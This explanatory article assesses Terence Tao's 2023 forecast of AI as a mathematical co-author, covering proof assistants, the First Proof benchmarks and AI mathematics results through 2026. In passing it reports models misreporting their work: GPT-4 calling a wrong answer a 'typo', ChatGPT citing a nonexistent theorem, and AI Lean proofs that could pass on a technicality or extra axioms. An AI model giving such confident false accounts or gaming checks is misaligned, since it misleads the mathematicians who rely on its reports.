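# Terence Tao's 2023 forecast that AI would be a trustworthy mathematical co-author by 2026

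## What did Tao predict in 2023, and why did he expect it?

In *Embracing change and resetting expectations*, an essay dated 12 June 2023, Terence Tao predicted that by about 2026 artificial intelligence, combined with other software and used properly, would be a trustworthy co-author in mathematical research. Tao is a professor of mathematics at the University of California, Los Angeles, and won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, in 2006.

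### Language models and proof assistants

The prediction depends on two kinds of software with opposite faults. A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to continue almost any passage plausibly, one word or part of a word at a time. It can answer a prompt with a letter, a computer program or a mathematical argument, but nothing in this process guarantees that the argument is correct. In *Machine assisted proof*, Tao (2024) repeats an example from researchers who tested GPT-4, the OpenAI model he had access to when he wrote his 2023 essay. They asked it for 7 × 4 + 8 × 8. GPT-4 answered 120, then justified this with a step-by-step calculation that reached the correct answer, 92. When the researchers pointed out the mismatch, it called the 120 a "typo".

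A proof assistant is software that checks every logical step of a proof written in a formal language. It works roughly like a compiler, in that the code compiles only if the proof is valid. Tao's term for these programs in his essay is "formal proof verifiers", and the mathematicians discussed here mostly use one called Lean. Formalization means rewriting an ordinary proof in such a language, and autoformalization means having an AI do it.

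Proof assistants are hard to use because mathematicians must justify even obvious steps. The journalist Kevin Hartnett, in *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026), describes Tao's first serious attempt at formalization, in the autumn of 2023. In Lean, Tao had to find a lemma in Mathlib, the shared library of formalized mathematics, to show that three numbers greater than 1 add up to at least 3, a fact he had spent no time on when writing the proof on paper. He thought formalizing his ten-page proof might take a week, but it took nearly a month. In 2024 Tao estimated that a correct formal proof was about 20 times as hard to write as a correct ordinary one.

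### The essay and its one dated sentence

The essay belongs to the AI Anthology, a set of twenty essays that Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, assembled with OpenAI's support. In Microsoft's *Reflections on AI and the future of human flourishing*, Horvitz wrote that each contributor got early, confidential access to GPT-4, some case studies, and two questions: how might this technology and its successors contribute to human flourishing, and how might society best guide it? He wrote that the questions underlined the importance of an optimistic outlook. Contributors received no payment. Microsoft (2023) lists economists, doctors, lawyers and psychologists among the other essayists, so Tao was writing for general readers. His essay is under a thousand words long. Tao (2023) announced it on his blog about a week after its date.

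Tao made the forecast in one sentence. He wrote "I expect, say, 2026-level AI, when used properly ...", provided it was combined with "tools such as formal proof verifiers, internet search, and symbolic math packages". He expected the same in "many other fields as well".

Almost every part of that sentence is less definite than it looks when quoted. Tao attached no probability to "I expect", so he may have thought the outcome slightly more likely than not or nearly certain. He wrote "say" before the year, which makes 2026 an example, and holding him to 31 December 2026 would be more exact than he was. One sentence earlier he had used "2023-level AI" for GPT-4 and similar models, so "2026-level AI" presumably means the good models available to mathematicians in 2026. He did not say whether a model that a company keeps to itself would count.

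The list of tools is the most important part of the forecast, because Tao was predicting what an LLM could do in combination with them. Symbolic mathematics packages, such as Mathematica or SageMath, manipulate formulas exactly, and internet search lets a model look up a theorem that it might otherwise invent. An LLM that still made mistakes on its own would not prove Tao wrong, provided that the mistakes were caught. Tao does not name Lean in the sentence, but he did name it in a comment on his blog on 20 June.

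A skeptic should worry about the condition "when used properly", because it lets a defender blame any failure on the user. Tao probably had something fairly definite in mind, since in the same paragraph of the essay he insists on line-by-line reading and on the effort of human experts. But he gave no test for telling a bad tool from a bad user, and he named no problem, journal or benchmark by which to judge success. He also included "many other fields", but most of them have nothing like a proof verifier, so the reasons he gave for mathematics apply to them only in part.

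Tao also asked GPT-4 to improve the essay and posted the result next to his own text in *GPT-4 generated article*. Tao's sentence is vague, but GPT-4's version is vaguer. In it, AI is "poised to become a trustworthy collaborator" in research, education and countless other domains, with no year and no condition about proper use.

### Why he expected it

Tao argued for the forecast in a single paragraph. His posts, talks and articles from 2023 and 2024 fill in the steps.

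Tao's forecast started from what GPT-4 could already do for him. On 9 April 2023, Tao (2023) wrote on Mastodon that it had, for the first time, definitely saved him a significant amount of tedious work, in compiling statistics on about 200 speakers at a mathematics congress. It was less reliable in research. When he once asked it how to prove a combinatorial identity, most of its suggestions were generic or ones he had already considered, but one was generating functions, which encode a sequence of numbers as the coefficients of a power series. He had overlooked this technique, and it solved the problem fairly readily. In a discussion that OpenAI (2023) published that autumn, he said that a list of about eight ideas usually contained one or two useful ones. In a June 2024 interview, Scientific American's *AI Will Become Mathematicians’ ‘Co-Pilot’*, he lowered his estimate to one interesting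 suggestion in ten and called the other nine "rubbish". GPT-4 did therefore offer the "suggestive hints and promising leads" that his essay describes, but they were useful mainly to someone who could already tell which leads were good.

GPT-4's good and bad arguments were hard to tell apart because both read like an expert's. Style often reveals when a human's argument is hopeless, and Tao was used to being able to "smell out" such arguments, but he wrote that these signals were of little use with LLM text. In a Mastodon post from early 2023, he described the difficulty mathematically. Traditional software resembles a function *f*: *X* → *Y*, which returns the same output *f*(*x*) every time for a given input *x* and usually fails visibly when the input is bad. An AI tool resembles a probability kernel μ: *X* → Pr(*Y*), which returns a random draw from a distribution μₓ somewhat concentrated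 around the perfect answer *f*(*x*), and a wrong draw can look very like a right one.

One person replied that "somewhat concentrated" was a huge assumption, because texts with similar word statistics can differ in meaning. This is a serious objection for proofs, since changing a single symbol can make a correct proof invalid.

In the autumn discussion, Tao explained more fully how outside tools could help. He called inaccuracy the biggest weakness of current language models and thought formal checking had great promise as a complement. The LLM would have to write its output in a form that a proof verifier can check. If the output failed, the model would try again, and developers could also use the failures in training. Tao thought LLMs could in turn make formal languages, which put off most mathematicians, easier to use. An LLM might take an explanation in ordinary mathematical English,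 turn it into code line by line, and ask questions where it got stuck.

Tao had described half of this idea long before GPT-4. On 10 November 2014 he sat on a panel at Stanford with other winners of the new Breakthrough Prize in Mathematics, recorded as *2015 Math Panel with Donaldson, Kontsevich, Lurie, Tao, Taylor, Milner* (2016). He said that mathematicians might one day work in projects of hundreds of people and write their papers in "some language which some smart software will convert to a formal language". They would occasionally get a compilation error because the computer could not determine how they had derived a step. Hartnett reports that the moderator and the other laureates found this more preposterous than a suggestion in the same conversation that everyone is living in a computer simulation.

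Tao had a practical reason for wanting AI help with mathematics. He had taken part in the Polymath projects, open collaborations in which anybody could contribute to a proof in blog comments and a human moderator had to check every contribution. In 2014 he lacked the "smart software", and GPT-4 was the first plausible candidate for it.

Tao had little experience with proof assistants when he made the forecast. He started using Lean four months later, on 9 October 2023. He knew the field through the people in it, having helped to organize two workshops on machine assistance in mathematics that year. One of them, the National Academies' *AI to Assist Mathematical Reasoning* (2023), opened on the date of the essay.

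Tao argued least for the remaining step, that the models themselves would keep getting better. He mentioned "the far better accuracy of future AI tools" only in passing, and gave no trend line, estimate of computing power, or derivation of the year 2026. Probably no one could have derived it. In the autumn discussion, Jakub Pachocki, who had led the training of GPT-4, said that OpenAI could predict fairly confidently how well a larger model would guess the next word, but understood much less about how that translates into being useful.

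In comments under the blog post in June 2023, Tao wrote that GPT-4 was not "at the level of a genuinely competent collaborator yet". He had tried using it as a collaborator who suggests techniques and directions, with results he called "only mildly promising". He added that it might become a competent collaborator as the technology improved and people connected it to further tools. When another reader asked whether such models could help with peer review by spotting errors that referees miss, Tao replied that he did not think "unassisted error checking" would be feasible "any time soon". This is consistent with his forecast, because he was doubting only unassisted checking. In the same reply, he expected progress in the near future on using LLMs to semi-automate formalization in Lean, and he imagined journals offering faster refereeing to papers submitted with a formally verified proof.

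### Thirty attempts and a checker

The verifier matters so much because a model that is usually wrong can still produce a correct proof if it tries often enough, and the verifier can pick that proof out. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of producing a correct proof on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts is correct is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is about 96% for 30 attempts.

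On average, three of the user's thirty proofs are correct and 27 are wrong, all written in the same confident prose. A proof picked at random is still correct only 10% of the time. Reading all thirty line by line may well take longer than finding a proof unaided. If the attempts are written in Lean, the computer can check them, so the user has a 96% chance of getting at least one proof they know is correct.

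Experiments support this pattern. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, attempt competition-style mathematics problems up to 10,000 times each. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. These problems had no automatic checker, so the researchers tried choosing an answer by majority vote or with a second model that scored the candidates. Over the same range, the biggest gain from either method was from 40.50% to 41.41%. On tasks with an automatic checker, such as Lean proofs, the extra attempts directly increased the number of problems solved. The gap remained in *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), where going from 8 to 16 attempts on a set of hard problems raised the chance of having a correct answer among them from 60.32%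 to 68.93%, but the accuracy of the selected answer only from 37.87% to 37.99%.

The 96% rests on assumptions that real cases strain:

- **The attempts are independent and equally promising.** If "10%" means that the model always solves one problem in ten and never solves the others, thirty attempts are no better than one. Real models fall somewhere between the two extremes.
- **The checker never passes a wrong proof.** Suppose it passes 5% of them, and all of the correct ones. Then about 69% of the proofs that get through are correct. For a harder problem, on which the model is right 1% of the time, the figure drops to about 17%. Using other LLMs as judges may not help: *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that adding judges can make a wrong answer more likely to get through when the judges share blind spots.
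- **The proofs reach the checker in a form it can read.** If the model manages to formalize only half of its correct proofs, the chance of at least one verified proof falls from 96% to about 79%. The user also cannot tell from a failure to compile whether the mathematics was wrong or only the translation.

Lean comes very close to meeting the condition about wrong proofs, but it certifies only the statement that somebody typed in. In a February 2026 post, Tao warned that an AI-generated Lean proof can be worthless if it adds extra axioms, or if a subtle mistake in the formal statement lets the proof succeed on a technicality. Somebody who understands the problem still has to read the statement, though that is far less work than reading thirty proofs.

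### Three meanings of "trustworthy co-author"

Tao did not define the phrase, and people who argue over whether he was right can easily be arguing about different things.

One is the **level of contribution**, meaning how much of a paper's mathematical work the AI supplies compared with a human co-author. In his June 2023 comments, Tao described the pleasure of working at a blackboard with co-authors "exactly on the same wavelength" and looked forward to a similar conversation with an AI. His descriptions a year later were more modest. *Machine assisted proof* describes "a valuable assistant" that suggests ideas, filters out errors and does routine case checking, while humans explore the high-level concepts. In the *Scientific American* interview, he expected a "great co-pilot" within three years, to which a mathematician could hand a single troublesome step. A person who did only that much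 might be thanked in the acknowledgments rather than named as a co-author. These later remarks cannot settle what he meant by the forecast, but they suggest that he was not picturing an equal partner.

Another is **reliability**, meaning how far others can depend on the AI's mathematics being correct, with or without outside checking. This is the most direct meaning of "trustworthy". Tao noted that a traditional collaboration rarely has more than about five authors, partly because each has to trust and verify the work of all the others. In a Lean project, large numbers of strangers can work together because the software checks every contribution. Similarly, even a very unreliable LLM can be part of a reliable system if a verifier checks its output. Tao's sentence is about AI combined with such tools, so a fair test of his forecast should examine the combination. Whether anyone can rely on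 the model alone is a separate and harder question.

The last is **formal authorship**, where a paper names the AI as an author, with the credit and responsibility that brings. The essay touches on this only as an open question, when Tao asks how journals will change their "publishing and referencing practices". In the autumn of 2023 he spoke of AI systems becoming "fully-fledged members of the community" of mathematicians, and placed that "way in the future". So he probably wasn't predicting that papers would name AI as an author by 2026, even if that is what "co-author" literally means.

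## Did AI come to contribute as much as a human co-author?

In September 2024, fifteen months after the essay, Tao tried one of OpenAI's newer models on difficult mathematics. He said it felt like advising "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student", according to OpenAI's *Terence Tao* (2026), an article about a later talk of his. Supervising a student like that often takes longer than doing the work oneself, so AI was then still well short of a co-author.

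### From mediocre student to junior co-author

The first big claim of progress was wrong. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The problems come from a website where the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects more than 1,000 questions posed by Paul Erdős. GPT-5 had found published solutions that Bloom did not know about, which was useful but did not require a mathematician's skill.

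Real solutions came within about three months. Problem 728, on when one product of factorials divides another, was the first that an AI system solved by itself and for which no one could find an earlier solution in the literature. The system, Aristotle, wrote its proof in Lean, so few people could follow it. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) is a readable version that a human prepared and checked, though ChatGPT wrote much of the text.

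Tao called the solutions from around the turn of the year "cheap wins". Erdős's problems vary enormously in difficulty, and experts had never worked seriously on many of them. Anyone could run a model over hundreds of problems at little cost and keep the few that known techniques could settle. One example is Problem 1141, which concerns whole numbers *n* for which *n* − *k*² is prime for every *k* that has *k*² < *n* and shares no factor with *n*. In April 2026 Alexeev, Putterman and colleagues, of OpenAI, published an internal model's proof that only finitely many such numbers exist. They describe it as a short deduction from a theorem another mathematician had already proved.

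Tao said in The Atlantic in February 2026 that his forecast had turned out to be "almost exactly the schedule", with AI contributing like a junior human co-author. He was judging his own prediction, and the word "junior" does not appear in the 2023 sentence. But he had been describing AI as an assistant or a co-pilot since 2024, so this lower standard was not new in 2026.

In early March he told a conference at UCLA's Institute for Pure and Applied Mathematics that the models were "ready for primetime", because AI now "saves more time than it wastes". He was using it to search the literature, write code, make plots, run long calculations and test whether an approach was worth pursuing. OpenAI wrote in its article on the talk that he finds current models useful as assistants but not as peers, and less helpful for deep original ideas. The wording is OpenAI's, not Tao's, but a company that sells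 these models had little reason to understate his enthusiasm. It also fits what he told The Atlantic, since a junior co-author is not usually a peer.

### Who did what in Tao's Bernstein paper

A paper that Tao released the same month shows this division of labor in detail. It concerns interpolation, which means finding the simplest polynomial that takes given values at *n* chosen points. Small errors in the values can grow between the points, and the Lebesgue constant is the largest factor by which they can grow. Erdős proved that on the interval from −1 to 1, no choice of points brings this constant below (2/π) log *n*, apart from a bounded error. He and Paul Turán asked whether the same limit holds on every shorter piece of the interval. In *Local Bernstein theory, and lower bounds for Lebesgue constants*, Tao (2026) proved that it does. He also answered a further question of Erdős about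 the average growth instead of the worst.

AI mattered most for the average, as Tao explained in a blog post of the same title (2026). He first found a simpler "toy" version of the problem. Take a trigonometric polynomial *P*, which is a sum of sine and cosine waves with frequencies up to *n*, and suppose it has 2*n* zeros *x*ₖ between 0 and 2π. Tao wanted to show that

∫ |*P*(*x*)| d*x* × Σ 1/|*P*′(*x*ₖ)| ≥ 8.

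He could not prove the inequality. AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs to find better numerical answers. Its results indicated that the inequality was true and that a pure wave gives exactly 8, but they offered no direct clue to a proof.

Tao then realized that he could treat the two factors separately. He slightly disturbed a pure wave and guessed from the result that the first factor is always at least 4*A*, where *A* is the amplitude of the highest-frequency wave in *P*. AlphaEvolve's numbers supported this guess too. Tao still did not see why it should be true, so he gave the question to ChatGPT Pro, which identified it as a known type of approximation problem and proved the guess.

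The proof is short. Rescale and shift *P* so that its highest-frequency wave is cos *nx*, which makes *A* equal to 1. Let *s*(*x*) be the square wave that equals +1 where cos *nx* is positive and −1 where it is negative. Since *s* is never larger than 1 in size,

∫ |*P*(*x*)| d*x* ≥ ∫ *P*(*x*) *s*(*x*) d*x*.

The square wave contains only the frequencies *n*, 3*n*, 5*n* and so on, so the lower-frequency waves in *P* contribute nothing to the integral on the right. This leaves ∫ |cos *nx*| d*x* = 4.

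For the second factor Tao needed a lower bound of 2/*A*. AlphaEvolve's results again suggested that the bound was plausible, but ChatGPT's method did not seem to apply, and Tao switched to pen and paper. He eventually noticed that the sum looked like a sum of residues, which complex analysis can convert into an integral around a contour, and he proved the bound that way. Multiplying 4*A* by 2/*A* gives 8. He then adapted the argument from the toy problem to the original one himself.

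AI also did many smaller jobs. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude found many of the references, and their suggestions led to the proof of another lemma. Gemini drew most of the plots. Nat Sothanaphan, who had been discussing the problem with Tao, used GPT to rigorously prove one claim in the argument.

Tao chose the problem, simplified it, split it in two and finished it, while ChatGPT supplied one important idea that he did not have. This is almost exactly the "co-pilot" role he had described in 2024. A graduate student who contributed that idea, the literature search and the figures might well have been a junior author. The paper is weaker evidence about what other mathematicians could get from the same tools, because finding the right inequality to ask about was a large part of the work. Tao thought AI could quite possibly have helped with the remaining steps too if he had needed it.

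### First Proof, the controlled evidence

One successful paper does not show how often AI helps. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Tao (2026) complained that in most of the public evidence "successes are announced and failures are not", and that companies often leave out the number of attempts, the human help and the cost. The only results he cited as an independent assessment came from First Proof.

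In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published *First Proof*, a set of ten questions from their own research. They had solved each one with a proof of about five pages or less but had never put the answers online. Anyone could try the questions for about a week before the answers were released. *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the best public models had proved only two of the ten in the team's own tests beforehand. Outside groups that linked several models together proved one more. OpenAI's internal model appeared to prove five and Google DeepMind's Aletheia six, though experts disagreed about one of Aletheia's proofs. Together, AI systems at least partly solved as many as eight. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, found this better than he had expected, but said the models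 had also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage".

This first batch was an experiment rather than a proper test, because the companies ran their own systems. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that its staff sometimes suggested retrying promising strategies and, for some problems, picked the best of several attempts. Nobody outside the company can tell how much those choices helped.

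The organizers fixed this in the second batch by running the systems themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three academic "harnesses", programs that call models many times and check their work. Each system had 24 hours for ten new problems, with no human help. Thirty experts refereed the anonymized solutions, and a solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution. Tao was a principal investigator for one of the harnesses, so he was not a neutral observer.

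The problems were at about the level of a junior researcher's work. The contributors of a problem on von Neumann algebras estimated that a strong third- or fourth-year graduate student would need two or three weeks to solve it. A problem on a stochastic differential equation had taken a team of mathematicians four to five weeks, and the harness ProofCouncil produced an essentially flawless proof for $313.

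Most attempts with the harnesses cost tens to hundreds of dollars per problem, while ChatGPT alone cost about $12. The most expensive attempt cost $951 and was on a geometry problem on which no system made substantial progress. ChatGPT's answer to that problem cited a nonexistent theorem that was almost exactly what it had to prove.

First Proof largely answers the objection about unannounced failures, because the organizers chose the problems in advance and published every solution, good or bad. They had also tested the candidate problems on several public models, which solved none of the final ten, so easy problems did not inflate the score. But the seven successes are the total across four systems, and ten problems is a small sample. Even if the problems were a random sample, seven successes would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

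A third batch followed in October, with proofs of up to twelve pages:

| Batch | Who ran the systems | Best single system | Solved by at least one system |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Participants | About 6 of 10 | Up to 8, some only partly |
| June 2026 | First Proof | 6 or 7 of 10 | 7 |
| October 2026 | First Proof | 9 of 10 | 10 |

The June figure for the best single system comes from Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. First Proof (2026) reported that ProofCouncil solved nine problems in October for $1,888. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven without a harness for $36 in total. A system built on Kimi K3, which anyone can download, solved none. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling the second and third batches because both the problems and the scoring changed. The improvement from seven to ten is therefore only a rough guide, but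 the fall in cost is hard to dismiss.

Another way to avoid selective reporting is to pick problems at random. Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, drew 200 conjectures from recent papers and had OpenAI's models try to settle them. The models proposed 55 proofs and 70 counterexamples, and 84% of these passed a check by another copy of the same model. No expert checked them, so the true success rate is probably lower. Some of the counterexamples were trivial, such as a graph with a single point, and worked only because the conjecture's author had left out an obvious condition. Pointing out such an omission is helpful, but a human colleague would not expect co-authorship for it.

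### Results from May to December 2026

In April 2026, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* reported that some AI results matched discoveries in professional journals, but that none was a world-beating breakthrough. The first such breakthrough came a month later.

In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. Erdős had proposed in 1946 that among *n* points in the plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than *n*. The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems* reported that Tim Gowers, another Fields medalist, said he would recommend the proof without hesitation to *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most selective journals in the field. Over the summer OpenAI announced ten further results, which Bloom considered more significant than the one in May. OpenAI's *Ten advances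 in mathematics and theoretical computer science* put the cost of finding all ten solutions at roughly $2,000.

By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had disproved the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The conjecture was that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse if its Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the map stretches volume near each point, is a nonzero constant. Tao wrote on his blog in July that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and that brute force would be highly unlikely to find it.

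On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. It shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds even when the outside force on the fluid is smooth. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours, though mathematicians dispute how much it owes to earlier human work. In November Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a proof that needs no outside force. They relied heavily on AI, so their proof is closer to a co-authored result.

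OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture came out on 6 October. The result implies that for many optimization problems, improving even slightly on the standard approximations is as hard as solving the hardest problems in a large class called NP. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported on his blog that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

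OpenAI released hundreds of other results the same day. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372, from about 4,000 problems that OpenAI had given its model. OpenAI described 63% of these results as full solutions, so it claimed to have fully solved about 6% of the problems. It published the prompts for only ten results, so outsiders cannot judge how much guidance its staff gave the model on the rest.

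Two more famous problems were solved before the end of the year. The Riemann hypothesis was proved with AI in November. It states that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line, which tightly controls how the prime numbers are spread out. In papers dated 4 December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. GeekRadar reported that it constructed "exotic" spheres, spaces that can be matched to the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly.

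### Choosing problems and building theories

By early 2026, AI contributed as much as Tao had forecast, if "co-author" means a junior one. It then far exceeded the forecast in problem solving. Very few human co-authors have ever settled a problem as hard as the ones AI settled, and none has settled several in eight months.

But people had posed all six of these famous questions long before. Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859, and even the Unique Games Conjecture dates from 2002. The organizers of First Proof deliberately test only the last stage of research, when the question and the framework already exist. Abouzaid and colleagues wrote in their June report that they had no concrete proposals for measuring whether AI can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions. Tao wrote in his August essay that theory building matters at least as much as problem solving and needs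 its own analysis.

The evidence on those other parts of the job is limited and mixed. Quanta Magazine described cases in which algorithms formulated a conjecture, proved it and verified the proof with minimal human intervention, and Moshkovitz's remark suggests that at least one of the big proofs contains a new idea that others could build on. But Jenne and colleagues found very few new definitions in the models' answers to their 200 conjectures. They had asked only for proofs and counterexamples, though, so the task did little to encourage new definitions.

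## Can AI's mathematics be trusted, and can AI be an author?

Tao expected mathematicians to trust AI because other tools would catch its mistakes. He had little faith in the models' own judgment. In 2025 he described them as "overconfident undergraduates" who offer ideas but cannot tell the good ones from the bad, according to *When Terence Tao Says AI Crossed the Critical Threshold of Math Formalization*, an article about a later post of his. A human co-author who is sure of one lemma but not another can tell the others which one to check. If a model's output sounds equally confident about both, they have to check both. So the forecast depended heavily on how easy checking would become.

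### Formalization from 2023 to 2026

In November 2023 Tao, Timothy Gowers, Ben Green and Freddie Manners proved the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture. Roughly, the conjecture is that a set that barely grows under addition must resemble a subgroup. In the simplest case, *A* is a set of *n*-bit strings, added bit by bit modulo 2. If the set of all sums of two members of *A* is at most *K* times as large as *A*, then 2*K*¹² shifted copies of some subgroup no larger than *A* are enough to cover *A*. Tao and his collaborators split the 33-page proof into small lemmas that volunteers could pick from a public chart. More than twenty people formalized it in Lean in about three weeks, writing nearly all of the code themselves.

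On 21 June 2026 Tao posted that in recent weeks AI had finished almost every formalization task in another of his projects within hours. The project, based at UCLA, moves tedious numerical estimates from number theory into Lean. Only weeks earlier, volunteers had taken weeks to claim and finish similar tasks. That is a big change, but the comparison somewhat favors AI, because the volunteers' weeks include the time tasks spent waiting to be claimed, and people had already divided the work into well-defined pieces.

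By September, AI no longer needed people to divide the work into parts. An internal Anthropic model formalized a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London with a £1 million grant to formalize a different proof over five years, described this in Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog. In 11 days, the model worked through thousands of pages of literature and produced over 13.4 million lines of code. Buzzard compiled the code himself and found that it checks out. He also wrote that mathematicians learn "essentially nothing" from it about the theorem, which nearly all number theorists already believed. The formalization matters because the same method could work on new research.

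OpenAI's agents finished their Navier–Stokes proof on 5 September, and GPT-6 Astra formalized and verified it in Lean in another 17 hours, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). Buckmaster and Alpöge also used Lean to check the AI-assisted proof they released in September, which concerns the Euler equations for fluids without viscosity and allows a smooth outside force. Scott Aaronson reported that OpenAI released its proof of the Unique Games Conjecture with a Lean version, and GeekRadar reported the same for the main result on the four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. Two of the year's earlier results relied on people to check them. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians verified the disproof of the unit distance conjecture, and anyone who knows some algebra can check the Jacobian counterexample.

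Tao was right about both how and when AI's mathematics would become reliable. Even Lean specialists who worry about how people will use AI accept that it works. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) wrote in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that AI has become "remarkably good at proving theorems, both formally and informally".

### What a machine-checked proof leaves open

Somebody still has to read the formal statement that Lean certifies, as Tao warned in February. This is easy for Fermat's Last Theorem, because the statement takes one line and involves only whole numbers. Buzzard also ran a program called comparator, which checks that a Lean proof establishes a trusted version of the statement and uses no extra axioms. Reading the Navier–Stokes statement is more work, because a reader must also check the formal definitions of a smooth force, a solution and finite energy.

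The certificate also does not cover the written paper that comes with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) showed this in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* by writing a false proof of a true statement, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. Their proof factors the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², but the correct factorization is (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). When they asked GPT-6 Astra to turn their argument into Lean, it produced a valid proof using the correct factorization. The code compiled, which could mislead a user into thinking the original argument was sound.

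Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. One lemma in the written paper bounds *m* derivatives of a function's output using *m* + 4 derivatives of the input, while the closest Lean theorem needs *m* + 5. For another estimate, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different argument. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. But a mathematician who wants to reuse the lemma with *m* + 4 derivatives cannot rely on Lean and has to check the written proof.

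They also argue that faithful translation of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the classic example of a problem no program can solve. This matters less in practice than it may seem, because the result covers all possible texts, including hopelessly ambiguous ones, and does not rule out translating a particular clear paper correctly.

A correct formal proof can also be nearly useless for later work. The article about Tao's June post describes an expert's review of a theorem in algebraic geometry that Anthropic's Claude Code had formalized. Lean accepted the proof, but where the natural step was to show that two quantities were equal, the model had shown only that if one is zero, so is the other. This was enough for the theorem, but nobody could reuse it elsewhere. The model had also invented new names for things the library already contained. Tao had similar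 complaints about his own project, where AI's proofs ran hundreds of lines longer than human ones. This is one reason Avigad and colleagues oppose formalizing all of mathematics as quickly as possible, which they think would probably do "lasting damage".

A long formal proof is hard to learn from, though it is no less certain than a short one, because Lean checks every line equally strictly. Reading the Fermat code at one line a second, without stopping, would take about five months.

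### From a solution to a textbook

In his August 2026 essay, Tao divided problem solving into five stages:

1. **Generation:** somebody, or something, produces a proof.
2. **Verification:** people or software confirm that it is correct.
3. **Exposition:** an author explains it so that other mathematicians can follow it.
4. **Acceptance:** referees, editors and other mathematicians digest the result and start to use it.
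5. **Canonicalization:** the field restates the result in its natural generality, finds the right proof instead of the first one, and puts it into textbooks.

AI has greatly sped up generating proofs and, with Lean, verifying them. Tao expects it to improve at exposition too, but he thinks authors and their tools can't optimize acceptance, because it depends on other people. As a result, proofs are waiting for experts to review them. The Erdős problems site already holds dozens of AI-generated proofs. Many are probably correct, but for a substantial number, no expert has volunteered to check and vouch for them, and some of the people who submitted them have said they are not qualified to do so.

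Tao also argues that a proof's exposition can be too polished. When a human author struggles with a step, the text usually shows it, perhaps through an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark, and the reader learns where to slow down. AI often explains trivial steps at length and passes quickly over the new idea. Tao therefore proposes that authors not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He would call a proof that no human can explain "incomplete, even if it has been formally verified".

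This standard is much higher than correctness, and it might keep useful results out of circulation. As a partial solution, Tao has suggested having machines build libraries of rough proofs for people to refine, according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero*.

The mathematician Henry Cohn (2026) makes a stronger case for understanding in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*. He argues that people pose open problems mainly to invite others to investigate something, so a solution is valuable mostly for the insight it provides. Cohn had tried for years to solve a problem that Maryna Viazovska eventually solved, and she won a Fields Medal for that work. He considers her solution a clear gain for himself because it opened up research that he could join. By contrast, he says Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the *abc* conjecture, even if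 it is valid, has had little effect because other mathematicians have not been able to understand it fully.

Cohn thinks AI often produces "math slop", which may be correct and may even contain important new ideas, but is miserable to read. People produce slop too, but they usually clean it up before publishing. When a company releases hundreds of AI proofs at once, it leaves the cleanup to others. This resembles technical debt in software, the extra work that a quick solution leaves for later. Mathematicians get less credit for explaining a discovery than for making one, but some have started the cleanup anyway. In *oai-math-revised*, Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) invited students, professors and enthusiasts to rewrite OpenAI's proofs and add the missing citations.

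Cohn's argument is convincing about what mathematicians value, but weaker as an objection to Tao's forecast. A junior co-author who hands over a correct but ugly draft is still useful to a senior one who is willing to rewrite it. Such drafts become a serious problem when there is no senior co-author.

### Can AI find errors unaided?

In 2023 Tao doubted that unassisted AI would be able to catch errors in papers "any time soon", but it now catches some. When Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra about the Navier–Stokes lemma, it took less than three and a half minutes to identify the extra derivative and point to the relevant lines of the paper and the code. But they had told it which lemma they suspected, so they had already done part of the search.

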